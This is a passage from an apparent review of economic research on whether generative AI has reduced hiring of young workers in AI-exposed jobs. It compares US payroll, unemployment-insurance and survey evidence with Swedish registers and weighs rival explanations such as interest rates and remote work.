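y_oat = a_oa + c_ot + d_at + β × (Exposed_o × Young_a × After_t) + error

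where a now stands for the age group. The term c_ot removes anything that hits all ages in an occupation in a given month, and d_at removes anything that hits one age group in every occupation. If the gap is −15 points for young workers and −5 for older ones, β is −10.

The design assumes that, without AI, the exposure gap would have changed equally for young and old. This is doubtful in a hiring slowdown. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) points out that young workers rely on new vacancies and are often the first to feel a drop in hiring, whereas older workers mostly already have jobs. Exposed occupations also more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a general hiring freeze would hit the same group in which researchers look for AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that they find a similar divergence in jobs that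 don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, which addresses the concern about degrees better than the concern about hiring.

Older workers are also a poor benchmark if AI helps them. Suppose AI makes their experience more valuable and raises their gap to +4 points. The triple difference then becomes −19 points, but 4 of those points reflect older workers' gain, not harm to younger workers.

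The obvious test is whether young workers in the same occupations also fell behind in earlier slowdowns, such as 2008–09. The ADP sample starts in 2018, so it contains no ordinary recession, but registers that go back further cover earlier ones.

### Comparing jobs inside one firm

Young people in exposed jobs may cluster in firms that were heading for trouble anyway. Firm-by-month fixed effects deal with this by comparing only jobs within the same firm in the same month. In the version that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use,

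log(expected n_fqt) = a_fq + m_ft + β_qt

where n_fqt is the number of workers of a given age at firm f, in exposure group q, in month t. The term a_fq is the firm's usual number of workers in that group, m_ft is everything that hits the whole firm that month, and β_qt is how far the group has moved since the baseline relative to the least exposed group. If a firm loses a big client and cuts all its staff by 10%, m_ft absorbs the whole cut.

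The method assumes that a shock to the firm changes its more and less exposed jobs in the same proportion. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, claims that the method rules out interest rates as an explanation only if this assumption holds. It can fail at a mortgage lender, which needs fewer people to process loans when rates rise but the same number to clean the building. Loan processing is more exposed to AI than cleaning, so the regression would attribute the difference to AI. Remote work and changes in graduates' skills can also be mistaken for effects of AI, because they affect some jobs in a firm more than others.

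Researchers can check the design by looking for gaps within firms before 2022 and by repeating the regression for older workers, for whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues find effects close to zero. For young workers, the within-firm estimates point to a decline in exposed jobs, but their precision depends on which firms the researchers include. These estimates also changed more than the raw gap did when the team improved its data processing. Earlier versions of the study led with the within-firm estimate. The August 2026 version leads with the raw gap, which needs fewer modelling choices but rules out fewer other explanations.

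The most informative result from this design is the timing of the decline. In their February 2026 note, the same researchers reported that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 when firm-by-month effects are included. They also accepted that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall, and in doing so they conceded a good deal to Iscenko and Curto Millet. The later date makes AI a more believable cause of the decline from 2024 on, since firms had by then had time to change how they hired.

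The method can miss AI's effect on total jobs. If AI helps a firm win customers and the firm hires 10% more people of every kind, m_ft absorbs the growth and the estimated effect is zero.

### Why not compare the firms that adopted AI?

Comparing adopters with non-adopters seems to get around the whole problem of occupations that differ in a dozen ways. The regression is

y_ft = a_f + m_t + β × Adopted_ft + error

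where y_ft is headcount at firm f and Adopted_ft switches from 0 to 1 when the firm starts using AI. The assumption is that adopters would have grown like the others if they hadn't adopted. In October 2025 Chandar, who is also a co-author of the ADP study, wanted better data on when firms adopt, so that researchers could follow employment before and after.

The 2026 working paper *AI and Labor Around the World*, co-written by Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London, argues that studies of AI adopters struggle to separate AI's effect from four other factors listed by Brynjolfsson and colleagues: firms' choice to adopt, poor measurement, anticipation, and effects on the rest of the economy. Poor measurement puts AI users in both the adopter and non-adopter groups, which usually shrinks the estimate. Each of the other three can bias it in either direction.

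Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and British data from a survey of management practices suggest that the choice depends heavily on how well a business is run (Bennett School, 2026). In *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026), Klein Teeselink says that high achievers are also the first individuals to take up the tools. If well-run firms adopt AI and would otherwise have increased headcount by 6%, while other firms grow by 2%, an AI effect of −2 percentage points leaves adopters growing by 4%. Comparing the two groups would then suggest that AI added 2 points to headcount growth when it actually removed 2. Checking whether adopters were already growing faster reveals this bias if the difference is long-standing, but not if a firm buys AI because it has just won a large contract.

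Employers who expect AI to reduce their need for staff can stop hiring before they adopt it. In *Firm Data on AI*, Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the past three years, but the executives as a whole expected sizeable effects over the next three. The 734 executives surveyed in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) expected AI to cause small net job cuts in the near term.

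Suppose a firm with 100 staff plans to buy AI next year, so it doesn't replace 4 people who leave. It then buys AI and stays at 96. A study that measures the change in staffing from the purchase date finds no effect. If firms that haven't adopted AI are also hiring less because they expect to use it, AI has affected the comparison group too. An event study can reveal the first problem as a dip in staffing just before adoption, but the dip might equally mean that firms in trouble turn to AI.

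**Adopters affect their competitors.** An adopter may grow by taking work from firms without AI. If it gains 5 jobs and its rival loses 8, comparing the two gives a measured effect of +13 jobs although the industry has lost 3, so the estimate can have the wrong sign. The exposure design has the same problem when it compares occupations, as the four-row table showed.

Comparisons by exposure avoid some of this, because an occupation's score doesn't depend on what a particular employer does. Klein Teeselink compares more and less exposed firms in Britain, and reports that they followed similar trends until ChatGPT's release and diverged afterwards. He doesn't think the result proves that AI has replaced anyone. The divergence could all come from firms being unsure whether they will need people in a few years, which would be an effect of expectations about AI rather than of its use.

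*Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, links firms' answers about AI to W-2s, the wage statements that US employers file for each worker. It compares exposed with less exposed workers and tests whether the difference is larger in occupations where firms do their own AI research. A good manager who raises pay for everyone does not distort this comparison, but a firm that both invests in AI and happens to need more engineers still does.

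### Something that pushes firms towards AI

An instrumental variable is something that shifts adoption but affects the outcome in no other way. For a European firm, one candidate is how many similar American firms use AI. If AI suits the work of an industry, American firms in that industry will tend to adopt it, and their decisions can't depend on whether a particular manager in Lyon is any good. The estimate is then

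effect = (y_high − y_low) / (A_high − A_low)

where y is headcount growth and A is the share of firms using AI, for firms with high and low values of the instrument. Suppose 40% of European firms use AI where American adoption is high and 20% where it is low, and that headcount growth is 0.6 points lower in the first group. The estimated effect of AI is −0.6 / 0.2 = −3%.

Researchers can test whether the instrument shifts adoption, but they can't directly test whether it affects headcount only through adoption. Here it might not, because the industries that use AI most may have been slowing down worldwide after the pandemic. If that slowdown accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6 points, the true effect is −0.2 / 0.2 = −1%. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies any such error by five, so a weak instrument with a small flaw can produce a larger error than using no instrument. As a partial check, researchers can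 test whether the instrument predicts headcount growth in, say, 2015 to 2019, when there was no generative AI to adopt.

Even a valid instrument measures the effect only on firms that adopt AI because their industry does. The estimate leaves out firms that would have adopted it anyway, and AI may change those firms the most.

### Rollouts, staggered and random

Large employers often introduce a tool one office at a time. With linked payroll records a researcher can line the offices up by start date:

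y_gt = a_g + m_t + Σ_k β_k × (k months since office g started) + error

The bracket equals 1 when office g is k months past its start and 0 otherwise. The assumption is that the order of the rollout was unrelated to how each office's outcomes would have changed without AI. Researchers can partly test this by checking whether outcomes in early and late offices followed similar trends before either started. The assumption fails if managers begin with the offices that are growing fastest or those they plan to shrink.

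Comparing offices that adopt AI at different times can also hide its effect. Suppose AI lowers headcount by 2% in an office's first six months with the tool and by another 2% in the next six. Office A starts in January and office B in July. Between July and December both shrink by 2%, so a regression that uses A as the comparison for B gives an estimated effect of zero. Researchers therefore try to compare each office only with those that haven't started yet, but this is impossible once every office has the tool.

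Chandar prefers an experiment in which an AI company offers subscription discounts to randomly chosen firms. Because the choice is random, the discount would be unrelated to how well a firm is run or to its prospects, so it could also serve as an instrument in the formula above. Payroll records could supply the outcomes for years without surveying the firms again.

Such an experiment would have to be large. If the discount raises adoption by 20 points and AI cuts adopters' headcount by 2%, the two groups will differ by 0.4% on average. If firms' headcount growth has a standard deviation of 20 points, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 39,000 firms in each group. Chandar would have liked the experiment to start in the early days of AI. By March 2026, about half the clients of the payments company Ramp were already paying for AI, and a discount would mostly change how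 much AI such firms use.

*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field experiment by researchers at INSEAD and Harvard on the performance of firms that use AI. The experiment starts from the premise that having access to AI is different from knowing where in the business to use it. Offering firms a discount at random varies only their access, so a finding of no effect might mean that firms hadn't yet worked out what to do with the tool.

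Randomisation doesn't remove effects on competitors either. If firms with the discount take customers from firms without it, the experiment overstates the gain, as an ordinary comparison of adopters with non-adopters does. Offering the discount to every firm in some randomly chosen cities and to no firms in others would measure the effect on local rivals, such as accountants or estate agents, but not on those that sell nationwide.

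## Have US employers hired fewer young workers in jobs exposed to AI?

Payroll records and state unemployment-insurance records both show that young Americans' employment in jobs exposed to AI has fallen behind their employment in other jobs since late 2022, mostly because employers have hired fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI caused, since interest rates, remote work and disrupted schooling affected many of the same jobs over the same years.

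### The 19% shortfall

The best-known figures come from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who follow full-time employees at a fixed set of ADP's client firms. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4%, so the researchers see no sign of widespread job losses. Growth in exposed jobs may have stopped, however. Richardson, who writes for ADP Research, reports that employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.2% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, while employment in the least exposed occupations grew by 0.6%.

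Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If both groups start at 100, the less exposed group ends at 110 and the exposed group at 89:

89 / 110 = 0.81

Employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below the level it would have reached by keeping pace with less exposed jobs. Nearly half of the 21-point difference between the groups comes from growth in less exposed jobs, so the 19% shortfall doesn't mean that 19% of exposed jobs disappeared.

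The two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI accounted for about 57% of the age group's jobs in November 2022. Employment in those occupations fell 11%, which reduced the age group's total employment by about 6 percentage points. Growth in other occupations added about 4 points, so the total fell 1.9%.

Experienced workers in the same occupations did not fall behind. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. For those aged 26 to 30, it was 4.8 points lower. For the four age groups above 30, the estimates range from 1.4 points lower to 3.1 points higher, and none is distinguishable from zero.

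### Fewer hires, similar pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears on a firm's payroll who wasn't there the month before, and an exit when one drops off it. Since 2022, hiring and exit rates have both fallen at every age and level of exposure. Among young workers, exit rates fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, the opposite of what mass layoffs would produce. The employment gap between those jobs comes from hiring. The data don't distinguish resignations from dismissals, though, so if people are staying in their jobs because others are scarce, a fall in resignations could hide a rise in dismissals.

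Base pay has changed by similar amounts in more and less exposed jobs. Average pay could mislead, though, because a firm that stops hiring beginners is left with young staff who have been there longer and earn more. The researchers therefore looked separately at people who stayed with one employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay after inflation grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. Among young new hires, starting pay was not obviously related to exposure.

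Economists would normally expect falling demand for workers to lower their pay as well, so Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that researchers should track pay as closely as employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that pay may be slow to adjust. Their data also omit bonuses, commissions and company shares, which are largest in the most exposed, high-income occupations, so the study would miss any cuts to them.

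### Jobs that AI automates

If AI is behind the decline, employment should fall most where people use AI to do a task for them, and less where they use it to help with a task they still do. Anthropic labels conversations in its usage logs in roughly this way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put three measures into one regression: how much people use Claude for an occupation's tasks, what share of that use automates the work, and what share complements it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was 9.8 points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on the automation share. The gap was 3.6 points at ages 26 to 30 and smaller at older ages. The complementary share had no clear association with growth for the youngest workers, but was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

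Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this age pattern their most direct evidence on how AI might cause the decline, and neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously cause it. But the result relies on chat logs that overrepresent programmers, and users' occupations are guessed from the text. Later releases of the logs give a similar figure of 8.4 points, so the result doesn't depend on a single release.

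The researchers also tested whether AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind taught in textbooks, more easily than knowledge gained from experience. They had a language model rate how much each of ADP's 7,514 job titles relies on each kind. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, but this relationship is no longer statistically significant once they control for the share of graduates.

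A more direct test would compare employers that use AI with those that don't, but ADP anonymises its clients, so the researchers compared states instead. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19% in the states with the highest Claude use relative to the size of their workforce, and fell least in the states with the lowest use. This adds only a little evidence, because states with heavy use probably also have large technology industries.

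### How much the estimate moves

The table gives the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, in percentage points. Controlling for other explanations changes this gap far more in some cases than in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the sample of firms that ADP has served since 2018, because it covers more of the period before ChatGPT.

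| What the researchers control for | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

With the graduate control, the preferred sample shows a gap of 9.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a gap of about 19 points to a lead of about 1. In the other sample, the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The control may remove part of AI's own effect, so the estimate with it isn't necessarily better than the one without it.

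In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers rose in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed, so a problem specific to graduates can't fully explain the decline in exposed jobs. Where more than 70% have degrees, young workers' employment fell overall and exposure made little difference. Something may have hurt young graduates in general, or AI may have affected nearly all graduate jobs, and these data aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

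The gap is also much larger in ADP's sample than in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, with a confidence interval that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in ADP's data. In professional services, information and finance, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 21.3 and 23.1 points, but those sectors employ 34% of the young workers in the ADP sample and only about 22% nationally. The sources differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs grew 24.5 points faster than unexposed ones in the survey but 7.4 points more slowly in ADP's data.

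Some of that disagreement comes from the survey, because the Census Bureau changed how it estimates migration and therefore how it weights its 2024 respondents. Counting respondents without weights raises the survey's gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's. The decline among young office workers looks real, but this evidence doesn't support applying the 19% to the whole country.

The definition of the headline number changed between versions, so 13%, 16% and 19% do not form a trend. The August 2025 version reported a 13% relative decline and the November 2025 version 16%, both from comparisons of jobs within the same firm. The 19% in the August 2026 version comes from the simple calculation above. On that simple measure, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, a rise of 4 points, compared with the 6-point difference between the August 2025 and August 2026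 headline numbers.

The within-firm result has weakened since the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing ones. Their first version estimated a decline of 11.7 log points (roughly percent) for the most exposed fifth. With the same rules for which firms to include, the estimate is now 5.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the estimated decline for the second most exposed fifth rose from 10.5 to 12.8. With looser rules, the declines are 6.8 and 11.3 respectively, both statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report all of these estimates, but their new headline moves attention away from the one that had become less stable.

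### What state records show

Unemployment-insurance records cover nearly all employers, so they avoid the selection bias in ADP's client list. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau used them in *You’re (not) Hired* to track employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in each combination of industry and state. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, their employment fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of combinations and held steady in less exposed industries. A few sectors make up most of that top fifth, but Tucker finds the same relationship within most sectors.

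Tucker attributes most of the fall in employment to hiring, which dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out and stayed low. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025 because the workforce had shrunk. For example, an industry with 100 young workers that hires 20 each quarter has a hiring rate of 20%. If hiring drops to 17 and the workforce shrinks to 85, the rate is 20% again, although three fewer people get a job each quarter.

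Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reconstructed these statistics from the Census Bureau's public tables. They find that the number of new hires still employed at the end of the quarter fell by about 18% in exposed industries relative to others between the year before ChatGPT and the year to March 2025. Exits from continuing jobs also fell, by about 15%, as happens when there are fewer young workers left to leave.

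These records don't list workers' occupations, so a cleaner at an insurance company counts as working in an exposed industry, and a billing clerk at a building firm probably doesn't. Mixing jobs like this usually shrinks an estimate, so 12% could understate the fall in exposed occupations. The 12% figure could also reflect trouble in particular industries that was unrelated to their clerks or analysts.

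To test whether interest rates explain the relative decline in young workers' employment, Tucker estimated how each industry group's employment has responded to unexpected moves by the Federal Reserve. Exposed industries were no more sensitive than others on average, but monetary policy may still account for up to a quarter of the decline through mid-2025, or about 3 points if the decline is 12%. Tucker also finds some evidence that young and older workers in exposed industries had begun to diverge around the start of the pandemic. But when ChatGPT appeared, hires of young workers to replace departing staff fell abruptly compared with those of older workers in the same industries, and interest rates did not explain that drop.

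Household survey data also indicate that the problem is young people entering AI-exposed jobs less often, not losing them more often. *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by Dallas Fed economists Atkinson and Yamco, uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. The share of employed 20- to 24-year-olds working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Atkinson and Yamco found no rise in the number of young workers who lost such jobs and became unemployed, but fewer people were moving directly into these jobs from outside the workforce, as students do when they graduate.

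If everyone missing from those jobs had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be only 0.1 points higher. Atkinson and Yamco also explain that unemployment figures by occupation can miss this kind of harm because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A computer science graduate who never finds work as a programmer therefore doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

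### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

Iscenko and Curto Millet, the Google economists who blame interest rates, found in 238 million US job adverts that postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. On this account, employment did not start falling until November because firms that stop replacing people who leave take months to shrink. Companies also lacked the tools to replace staff with AI that early, since OpenAI's interface for building ChatGPT into other software arrived in March 2023 and ChatGPT Enterprise, with its data-privacy assurances, in August 2023.

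The same economists argue that a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers stop hiring for a year but dismiss no one. As workers age, the group aged 22 to 25 loses its 25-year-olds to the next group and gains no new 22-year-olds, so it shrinks by a quarter. The older groups stay the same size, because each gains as many people from the group below as it loses.

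The arithmetic is right, and it explains why employment in narrow young age bands reacts so strongly to hiring. But a hiring freeze caused by AI would have the same effect, so the arithmetic is not evidence about why firms stopped hiring. The effect of a short freeze should also wear off, because someone who was 22 in June 2022 was 26 by June 2026 and had left the group. If hiring had returned to normal in 2024, the group would have been refilling for two years, yet the gap in the payroll data kept widening while interest rates stopped rising and then fell. To explain this, the freeze would have to have lasted, which makes the 2022 rate rises a less plausible cause.

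Adverts for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, and junior ones stabilised sooner. This is a fair objection to the idea that AI mostly replaces beginners, since junior adverts should then have fallen further. The comparison isn't precise, because the data company that supplied the adverts infers seniority from their titles and descriptions.

Tucker finds an immediate drop in hiring that neither interest rate rises nor AI easily explains. The drop coincides more closely with ChatGPT's release than with the start of the rate rises eight months earlier. But few employers could have reorganised work around a chatbot within weeks, so if AI caused the drop, it must have done so by changing what employers expected.

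### Claims for unemployment benefit

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly federal reports on unemployment benefit claimants in each state to estimate the risk of being on benefit in 22 broad occupational groups. It divides the number of claimants in each group by the number of people employed in it. The risk is usually 20 to 80% lower in exposed occupations than in others, but the gap narrowed sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some later quarters. In the most exposed occupations, the risk began rising months before ChatGPT's release and levelled off afterwards.

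Frank and colleagues then show that the result depends heavily on the choice of model. If they assume that AI's effect begins in November 2022 and ignore interest rates, they find a large and highly significant rise in risk for exposed occupations. If they let exposed occupations respond differently to interest rates, the effect disappears. Estimates from studies that date AI's effect from ChatGPT's release may therefore reflect interest rates instead. But rates were high during most of the period when firms were adopting AI, so the model could also be attributing an effect of AI to rates.

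The claims data are a poor measure of how beginners are faring, for the reason Atkinson and Yamco give and because people without enough work history can't claim unemployment benefits. The data also cover all ages, and the payroll study finds no decline among older workers either. Early 2022 was an unusually good time for exposed workers. After ChatGPT's release, their unemployment risk was about the same as before the pandemic, so some of the apparent deterioration was a return to normal.

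The same team's evidence from 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles is stronger evidence against the AI explanation because it concerns new graduates. The classes of 2021 and later entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gaps opened months or even a year before ChatGPT's release. The team also matched graduates to millions of university syllabuses. After the release, graduates whose courses covered more of what language models can do found their first jobs faster, and earned more if they entered highly exposed occupations. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has devalued what universities teach, although students who choose such courses may differ in other ways.

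*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) examines layoffs using the occupation that each claimant selects on the application form. It found no statewide surge in claims from AI-exposed occupations through May 2026. These occupations accounted for 27.8% of new claims in 2017–19 and 30.3% in 2023–25.

Claims did rise in some groups. Claims from people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still around 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area rose by over 50%. The 2023 peak probably reflects technology firms laying off staff they had hired during the pandemic. Hyman and colleagues find the later figures harder to explain that way, but they don't attribute them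 to AI.

They also checked whether their data would reveal an AI layoff, using six large employers that had announced job cuts and blamed them on AI. In the weeks of the cuts, claims from these employers' former staff jumped from the usual level of about 100 a week, and roughly 58% of those affected filed within ten weeks. The data can therefore detect a mass layoff, but this check can't confirm that AI caused the cuts.

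Unemployment claims from young workers in exposed occupations did not rise disproportionately. Hyman and colleagues don't find this surprising, since young people are less likely to qualify for benefits or know about them. Another reason, based on the payroll study, is that employers seem mostly to have avoided hiring young workers rather than laying them off.

### Remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) find a rank correlation of 0.77 between occupations' scores for AI exposure and for remote work, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. They use online career profiles covering 243 million new hires, and 407 million job adverts, from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

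Lambert and Schindler test two possible explanations for the fall in junior hiring, AI exposure and remote work. When they test each score alone, the junior share of new hires had fallen by about 5 percentage points by 2025 in occupations two standard deviations higher on that score. When they include both scores, the remote-work effect remains, but the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that remote work reduces junior hiring partly because beginners cost more to supervise when staff work from home.

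Their most useful test uses firms' behaviour instead of the scores. They matched firms with similar mixes of occupations and compared those that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with those that didn't. The firms offering remote work hired a smaller share of juniors in 2023 to 2025. Firms choose whether to offer remote work, so the test has the same weakness as comparisons of AI adopters, but it is more informative than matching occupations to a score.

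Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on ADP's payroll data and found the opposite. With scores for both AI exposure and remote work included, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with a 1.5-point drop in the junior share of hires from 2019 to 2025, while remote work had a slightly positive effect. But the AI estimate is also flawed, because it was already −0.64 points in 2022, a year in which ChatGPT was available for only one month. More than a third of the effect therefore came too early to be attributed to ChatGPT.

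Because the two scores are so closely related, small differences in the data can decide which one a regression credits. The two causes may also be linked. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an article by the economist David Deming in the newsletter Forked Lightning, argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate tasks and put routine office work into a form machines can read. If so, remote work is part of how AI came to affect junior hiring, and a regression that treats the two as competing explanations will give a misleading answer whichever one it favors.

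### The same gap after earlier recessions

Tucker's data source goes back far enough to show whether young workers in these industries also fell behind in downturns before generative AI existed. Meng and Chen used it to compare three periods, keeping the same 21 states and the same set of exposed industries throughout. They measure how far workers aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries fell behind those in other industries, beyond any similar gap among workers aged 35 to 44. The table converts their figures to percentages.

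| Change in employment | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Young workers' extra shortfall in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The bottom row is almost the same in all three periods, so AI isn't needed to explain a gap of this size between young and older workers in exposed industries. The gap alone is therefore weak evidence of an effect of AI.

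After the earlier recessions in the table, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, whereas their employment has recently edged up. The US also had no recession between 2022 and 2025. Meng and Chen calculated the same gap for 30 three-year windows that mostly avoided recessions, and it usually fell between about −8% and +9%. Young workers' recent shortfall in exposed industries is well outside that range and is as large as those after recessions. AI could explain this, but so could a long hiring slowdown that never became a recession.

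Meng and Chen also shuffled the exposure labels among industries within the same broad sector and recalculated the gap 999 times. Gaps as large as the real one appeared in about 12% of the shuffles. This is at best suggestive evidence that AI exposure matters beyond the effect of being in a sector such as finance or information.

Their most recent figures come from the Current Population Survey and run to September 2026. Young workers' relative shortfall in exposed occupations averaged about 2% from November 2022 to June 2025, then about 12% from July 2025 onwards. AI would explain a decline that began in 2025 much better than interest rates would. But the survey is small and could reliably have detected only a gap of about 11% or more in the earlier period, so the decline may have begun sooner. The 12% figure also falls to about 2%, and is no longer statistically significant, when every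 combination of occupation, state and month is weighted equally instead of by its number of workers.

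## Do national registers in other countries show the same decline?

The evidence from national registers is mixed. In Sweden, employment of young workers has declined in jobs exposed to AI, and French employers have hired fewer young people on permanent contracts in such jobs. Finnish records show no decline. Norwegian records showed none until the spring of 2025, when a gap opened among the youngest workers, but the estimate is very imprecise. A register covers every employer, so these studies avoid the main weakness of the ADP sample. They have other weaknesses. For example, the Swedish result relies on occupation codes that are out of date for the months in which the decline appears.

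### Sweden

Since January 2019, Swedish employers have had to report each employee's pay to the tax agency every month. In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) linked these reports, up to June 2025, to each worker's age and occupation. They ranked occupations by DAIOE, the Swedish exposure index, and split them into four groups. Using the firm-by-month design of the American payroll study, they compared employment in the most exposed group with employment in the other three at the same employer.

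Among workers aged 22 to 25, the gap stayed close to zero through 2023, then reached 2.9% in the first half of 2024 and 5.5% in the first half of 2025. The gap for ages 26 to 30 followed a similar path and reached 4.9%. It was 1.3% at ages 31 to 34 and smaller for workers in their late thirties and forties. Averaged over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, the fall for the youngest group is 1%, so the headline figure depends on the last 18 months of data.

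The decline came mostly from hiring. In the online magazine ProMarket, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues report that the change in departures was only about a quarter as large as the change in hires. Swedish employment law follows a last-in-first-out principle, under which employers lay off the newest staff first, so widespread redundancies should have sharply increased departures among young people.

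The average fall was 1.6% for young women and 0.7% for young men. About two-fifths of the difference arises because women more often work in payroll, administration and customer service. The researchers are cautious about the rest because young men's employment in less exposed jobs was also shrinking, which makes the men's fall look smaller. Women are also concentrated in exposed jobs in France, where they hold 63% of the 4.5 million most exposed jobs, compared with 49.5% of all employee jobs (Loupia, 2026, *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*).

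The biggest doubt about the Swedish estimate concerns its occupation data. Workers' occupations come from a separate annual register, which the study has only through 2023. For 2024 and 2025 the researchers use each worker's 2023 code, or an older one if that is missing. Workers without any code drop out of the analysis, and their share rose from about 10% through 2023 to 20% in 2025. Other workers stay in with outdated codes. Suppose a firm employs ten young accountants and each year replaces three of them with graduates who worked in shops as students. In 2024 the data would show seven accountants and three shop assistants, an apparent 30% fall in exposed jobs, even though the firm still employed ten accountants.

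Lodefalk and colleagues say that outdated codes of this kind would shrink the measured differences between age groups, but the example suggests they would widen them. The error would also grow each year after 2023, affect people in their twenties most, and look like a fall in hiring, which is the pattern the researchers found. As for workers without codes, they report that only 13% of young people who first appeared in the data in 2023 worked in the most exposed quarter of occupations, so leaving out new entrants should mainly shrink the comparison group. This evidence doesn't address workers whose codes are wrong.

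The Swedish decline may still be real. The American payroll study's within-firm estimates also became significant only in 2024, and those data don't have this problem. The Swedish paper already takes the share of women in each occupation from the 2024 occupation register, so rerunning the employment estimates with that register would show how much of the 5.5% decline remains.

A second technical choice probably makes the estimate too small. The researchers add one to every headcount before taking its logarithm, so that employers with no young staff in a given group stay in the sample. In this age group, 70% of the headcounts are zero. If an employer goes from two young programmers to one, the formula gives a drop of ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41 instead of ln 2 = 0.69, so it understates declines in small teams. The Finnish and Norwegian within-firm estimates below use Poisson regression, which handles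 zeros without this adjustment.

### Swedish job adverts and the April 2022 rate rise

The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, first raised its interest rate in April 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months later. Lodefalk and colleagues use the gap to test which event the fall in job adverts followed. They have 4.6 million adverts from Platsbanken, the public employment service's job site, for January 2020 to February 2026, and estimate

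log(adverts_ot) = a_o + m_t + β₁ × (Exposed_o × AfterRise_t) + β₂ × (Exposed_o × AfterChatGPT_t) + error

AfterRise equals 1 from April 2022, AfterChatGPT equals 1 from December 2022, and Exposed equals 1 for the most exposed quarter of occupations. β₁ should be negative if interest rates caused exposed occupations to lose more adverts than others, and β₂ should be negative if AI did.

Adverts fell in all four exposure groups after the rate rise. They fell about 12% more in the most exposed group than in the others, and a further 6% after ChatGPT's release, though that further fall is not distinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that interest rates explain the general decline in adverts better than AI does. In the United States, *You're (not) Hired* attributes at most a quarter of young workers' relative decline to monetary policy.

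The result of the Swedish test depends on the exposure index, which makes it less decisive. When the researchers replace DAIOE with the Eloundou score, the relative fall is about 2% after the rate rise and 9% after ChatGPT, and only the 9% fall is significant. The two indexes put 85% of occupations in the same exposure quartile, so the remaining 15% are enough to change the apparent cause from the rate rise to AI. With either index, the effects fade when the researchers compare occupations only with others in the same broad group.

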